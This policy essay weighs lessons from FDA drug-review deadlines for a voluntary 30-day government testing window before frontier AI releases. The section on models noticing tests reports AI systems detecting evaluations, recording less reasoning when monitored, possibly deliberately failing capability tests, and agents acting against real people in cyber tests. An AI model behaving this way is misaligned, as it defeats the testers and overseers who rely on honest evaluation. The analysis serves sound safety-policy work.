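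Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2008 and 2012 studies of FDA deadlines, has also asked how well drug regulation fits AI. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must first test a product and the regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Under the June 2026 order, companies choose whether to take part and the government can't refuse a release, so the 30-day window is not approval regulation. Evidence about FDA approvals applies to it only where the two systems work alike.

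### Pressure from a visible date

Everyone notices when a company postpones a launch, but if testers overlook a model's dangerous ability, months may pass before anyone finds out. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Carpenter and colleagues argued that a similar imbalance gives FDA officials a reason to put punctuality ahead of care. That reason is probably at least as strong in AI review.

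However, the FDA itself is penalized when its reviews run late, whereas delay under the June order mainly hurts the company, which loses sales if it waits. Government testers who haven't finished by launch day haven't missed an official goal. Cohen and colleagues suspect that drug regulators lean toward approval partly because the public compares them by how many drugs they approve, and nobody keeps a similar count for AI testers. AI testers may still feel hurried, because a finding is much less useful after the launch and because the president called off an earlier version of the order for fear of slowing American companies.

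Work is also likely to pile up at the end of a review. Companies submitted about a quarter of their label changes to the FDA in the last two weeks of the process, and AI testers will similarly have to agree with the company on what they found and what it should fix. These tasks take up a larger share of a short window. Suppose testers need five days to set up a model and adapt their tests, and another five to write up and discuss the results. A 14-day window would leave four days for testing, a 30-day window 20 and a 90-day window 80, so tripling the window from 30 to 90 days would quadruple the testing time.

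### A window that ends in release

An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can decline the drug and wait for a resubmission, but a tester under the June order has nothing to approve or decline. The tester therefore can't be tempted to approve a doubtful product to finish on time, which is the central concern in the drug debate. But the tester is still short of time, and the default still favors the company. The closest evidence for that combination comes from the patent office, where examiners with fewer hours granted more weak patents.

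The likely error is that people will mistake an incomplete test for a clean result. If testers finish half of their planned tests and find nothing, the company can truthfully announce that the government found no serious problems. Testers could guard against this by publishing a list of the tests they had no time to run.

Selection could also look like a deadline effect. The company decides when to hand over its model, and the companies facing the most competition may leave the least time for testing. If briefly tested models later cause more trouble, the cause may be the short test, or it may be that the company built the model in a hurry.

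### Testers who have to produce the evidence

FDA reviewers start with most of the evidence in hand. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes how the agency follows a company's trials on roughly the same schedule as the company does, then receives a massive file of the results. AI testers have to do much of the equivalent work during the review window. In this respect, a short window looks riskier for AI than for drugs, because AI testers who run short of time may never produce some of the evidence, while FDA reviewers give less attention to evidence that already exists. The difference is smaller if the AI company shares thorough tests of its own.

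Drug reviewers also know better than AI testers what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is, and trials are large enough to reveal common harms. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything comparable for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the most important obstacle to copying the FDA. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws, with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. The designers of those tests hadn't imagined a severe enough fall in house prices. Extra weeks of AI testing will help reveal unforeseen dangers only if testers use the time to look beyond the dangers they already test for.

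Outsiders can't always check the results, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The testing group could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen that evidence, so its assessment may well be sound. But the FDA was able to challenge the 2008 study drug by drug because the approval dates and warnings were public, and outsiders can't challenge METR's assessment in the same way.

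Running tests is also riskier than reading a file. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in its cybersecurity tests took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing only around October 1, after tightening controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. A fixed 30-day window that fell within that pause would have ended before the institute could run its highest-risk evaluations.

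### Taking a model back

A company can switch off or restrict a model on its own servers within hours. Mistakes about such a model should therefore be easier to correct than a bad drug approval, provided somebody notices them. But switching off the model won't, for example, take away a working attack program that hackers have already used it to write.

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running and modifying it, whatever its developer or a government later decides. A hasty release therefore does the most lasting damage when the model is open-weight, but the August framework exempts those models and covers the ones that are easiest to withdraw.

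A longer review also offers less protection with an AI model than with a drug. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a failed drug sits on the shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use it, whereas someone may steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. Developers and customers can also change a model after its release, by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so that the test results describe a version people no longer use.

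### Models that notice the test

Unlike a drug, which acts on the liver in the same way whether or not a regulator is watching, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. A longer review won't necessarily fix that.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

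A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave better, but OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. A model might also recognize a test and leave no written sign of it if it can do enough reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the earlier models that AISI tested was about six minutes.

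In Carpenter and Grimmer's model of drug review, the regulator's uncertainty keeps shrinking as it waits, but waiting doesn't reduce the error that arises when an AI model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Suppose an AI model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. After 30 days, testers might estimate the rate at between 0.5% and 1.5%. With three times as much data, they might narrow that to between 0.7% and 1.3%. Both ranges miss the 5% rate in ordinary use, so the longer test only makes the testers more confident in a wrong estimate.

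A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of ability less than tests of how it chooses to behave. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, testers have solid evidence that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence because the model might have failed on purpose to hide its skill. The classified test behind the June order measures hacking ability, so awareness should distort it less than it would a behavioral test.

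### Thirty days or ninety

Even if all the other steps held, the drug studies would not show that a 90-day window is safer than a 30-day one. They compare drugs approved near the goal date with drugs approved at other times under the same goal. Researchers could find twice as many problems near the goal date as at other times, under both a six-month and a 12-month goal, without learning which goal was safer.

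Carpenter and colleagues argue that longer deadlines let officials look for more information and so make fewer wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, but they didn't test this part of their theory. The closest thing to a test in the drug data suggests the opposite. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events after the shortest reviews, probably because those applications were simpler.

The AI window would also leave researchers without a comparison group. Because the 30 days end at the planned release to partners, nearly every release would come near the deadline. To learn whether the window's length matters, researchers would need to compare models that got more or less testing for reasons unrelated to their risk, as in the patent study.

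Experience with AI testing is more relevant here than the drug data. One tester recalled that it took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. This is one person's recollection about an old model, but it bears directly on the choice between a 30-day and a 90-day review window.

A longer window could also keep others from testing a model. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that, while the administration was preparing the 90-day draft, it was unclear whether a company that shared a model with the US government could also share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

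### How far AI moves during a review

The main argument for short review windows is that AI changes quickly. METR measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during a review of *m* months.

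| Length of review | Doublings | Task length at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| 6 months (priority drug) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 months (standard drug) | 2.8 | 6.9 |

If the best models could handle ten-hour tasks at the start of a ten-month review, the best models at its end would handle tasks of about 69 hours. The model under review would by then be far less capable than the newest ones. After 30 days the best models would handle tasks of about 12 hours, and after 90 days about 18. This is a strong reason not to copy the FDA's review times, but a weaker reason to prefer 30 days to 90, since both are shorter than the time task length takes to double.

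The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a ten-month review would still span at least two and a half doublings.

It is harder to know what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measures greatly exaggerate what models do in real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's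 internal figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a long review delays less progress than the table implies.

Danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length. But longer tasks take longer to test, so if tasks keep getting longer, testers will get less done each year in a fixed 30-day window.

### How many releases a study would need

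Researchers won't soon be able to settle the question by counting, as they did with drugs. Suppose that 3% of the models released after a long window later cause a serious problem, compared with 6% of those released after a short one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need roughly this many releases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

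Here p₁ is 0.03 and p₂ is 0.06, and the 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The comparison would need about 750 releases in each group, or 1,500 in total, whereas the 2012 drug study had 337 drugs. Even if companies released 50 frontier models a year, half of them under each window, collecting the data would take 30 years. Several releases built on the same model may also share the same flaw, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of separate drugs.

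The drug studies found significant differences in smaller samples because the differences they measured were larger. Small studies tend to reach significance when they happen to overestimate a difference, and the later corrections reduced the 2008 estimates.

Researchers could instead count a more common failure, such as users getting around a model's safeguards. If this happened to 20% of models in one group and 40% in the other, about 80 releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But a higher rate of minor failures might be a poor guide to the rare disasters that worry governments most.

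### Arguing from drugs to AI

People who want an FDA for AI generally care more about the power to keep a product off the market than about how long the review takes. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that needs approval to sell anything will produce the evidence, whereas AI companies can treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive. A regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more, and it has reason to stay on good terms with an agency that will also judge its next product.

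If that is right, the evidence a company must provide when the window opens may matter more than the window's length. The June order gives companies no comparable reason to produce evidence, because they can release a model whatever the testers find.

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how a medicine that nobody had tested for safety killed patients in the 1930s. A year after the scandal, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale, which the essay credits with building public trust. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulation took far longer than a year to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government act only once a drug was on sale, and proof that a drug works was not required until 1962. They also see a problem with learning from disasters this way, since the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

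*Certified Safe* (2024) likewise supports serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends several preparatory steps before governments apply it.

The opposing case is based on the harm that delay does. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Kevin Hassett's comparison of AI review with drug approval, gives the example of beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first one in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that these delays caused thousands of deaths a year, for which the public rarely blames the agency. Delaying an AI model might do more harm than delaying a drug, because so many industries could have used the model. The article also argues that long reviews favor big companies, and that requiring approval for a tool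 that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

These objections are serious for a long, compulsory review but much weaker for a voluntary 30-day one. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a typical AI model is in use, but most of those years go to research and trials. The FDA's review takes six to 12 months. A 30-day review would use 7 to 10% of an AI model's useful life, a 90-day review 20 to 30%, and a ten-month review at least two-thirds. Customers could keep using the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement. The article itself supports voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer systems, both of which the June order provides.

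Carpenter and Ezell take a position between these camps. They think the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but that governments could create them by learning from lighter rules. In his separate essay from the same year, Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which makes them more worth trying. The 30-day window could be one such trial, but outsiders have little chance of learning anything from it because the White House has kept the framework secret.

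### Choosing the terms of a window

Of the options, hiring more testers depends least on the comparison with drugs. It adds hours of testing without delaying a release. At the FDA, more staff meant faster reviews, although nobody has shown that this made near-deadline approvals safer. The main cost is money, and AI companies will compete for the same people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

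AI can help with some of the work. IFP, a think tank, has proposed that the FDA use it for routine tasks such as document review, to free reviewers for analysis. But AI can't yet replace the people who design tests of AI models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of their ideas useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

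Governments could also pause the clock when a company hands over a model late or leaves out information. The FDA's filing period for new molecular entities does something similar. An AI review window would have to start on the day the testers have working access, instead of being counted back from the launch. Companies would then find it harder to plan a launch, and testers who were short of time might ask for one more document just to stop the clock. A fixed list of what the company must supply on the first day would make it harder for testers to do this.

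An extension for cause would help when testers find something alarming in the last week. They might get another 30 days, once, if they describe the specific problem in writing. This is stricter than a general right to more time, and it would not delay models that raise no concerns. But the rush may move to the new date, much as FDA approvals of priority drugs had a second peak three months after the goal date. An extension that binds the company would also let the government delay releases, which the industry feared from the start.

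The most drastic change would be to end release by default, so that a company had to wait for the testers' approval. Companies would then have the incentive AI Now describes to produce evidence, and a model could no longer go on the market just because testing was unfinished at the deadline. But any shortage of testers would delay good models along with bad ones. Testers would also face a pressure they don't face now, to approve models by the deadline, which is the problem the drug studies examine.

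Staged release limits the harm a model can do while people learn more about it. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions. Testers who run 3,000 sessions have a 26% chance of seeing it. If trusted partners then run 30,000, they have a 95% chance. But a partner phase longer than the June order requires would give the chosen partners a bigger head start over everyone else, and one careless partner could leak the model's abilities to people who would misuse them. Staged release doesn't work for open-weight models once the weights are public.

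A second review after release suits AI better than it suits drugs, because a company can restrict a hosted model quickly. Cohen and colleagues wanted the extra check on hurried approvals to come before a drug went on sale. For a hosted model, it could come two or three months after release. Testers would then have records of ordinary use, which gives the model fewer cues that it might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that tracking what AI agents do in use is increasingly critical to safety.

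However, some harm could happen before the second look, and the second look may never take place. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another eight for review. AI testers would be even more tempted to move on, because the next model would probably need testing by the time the second look was due.
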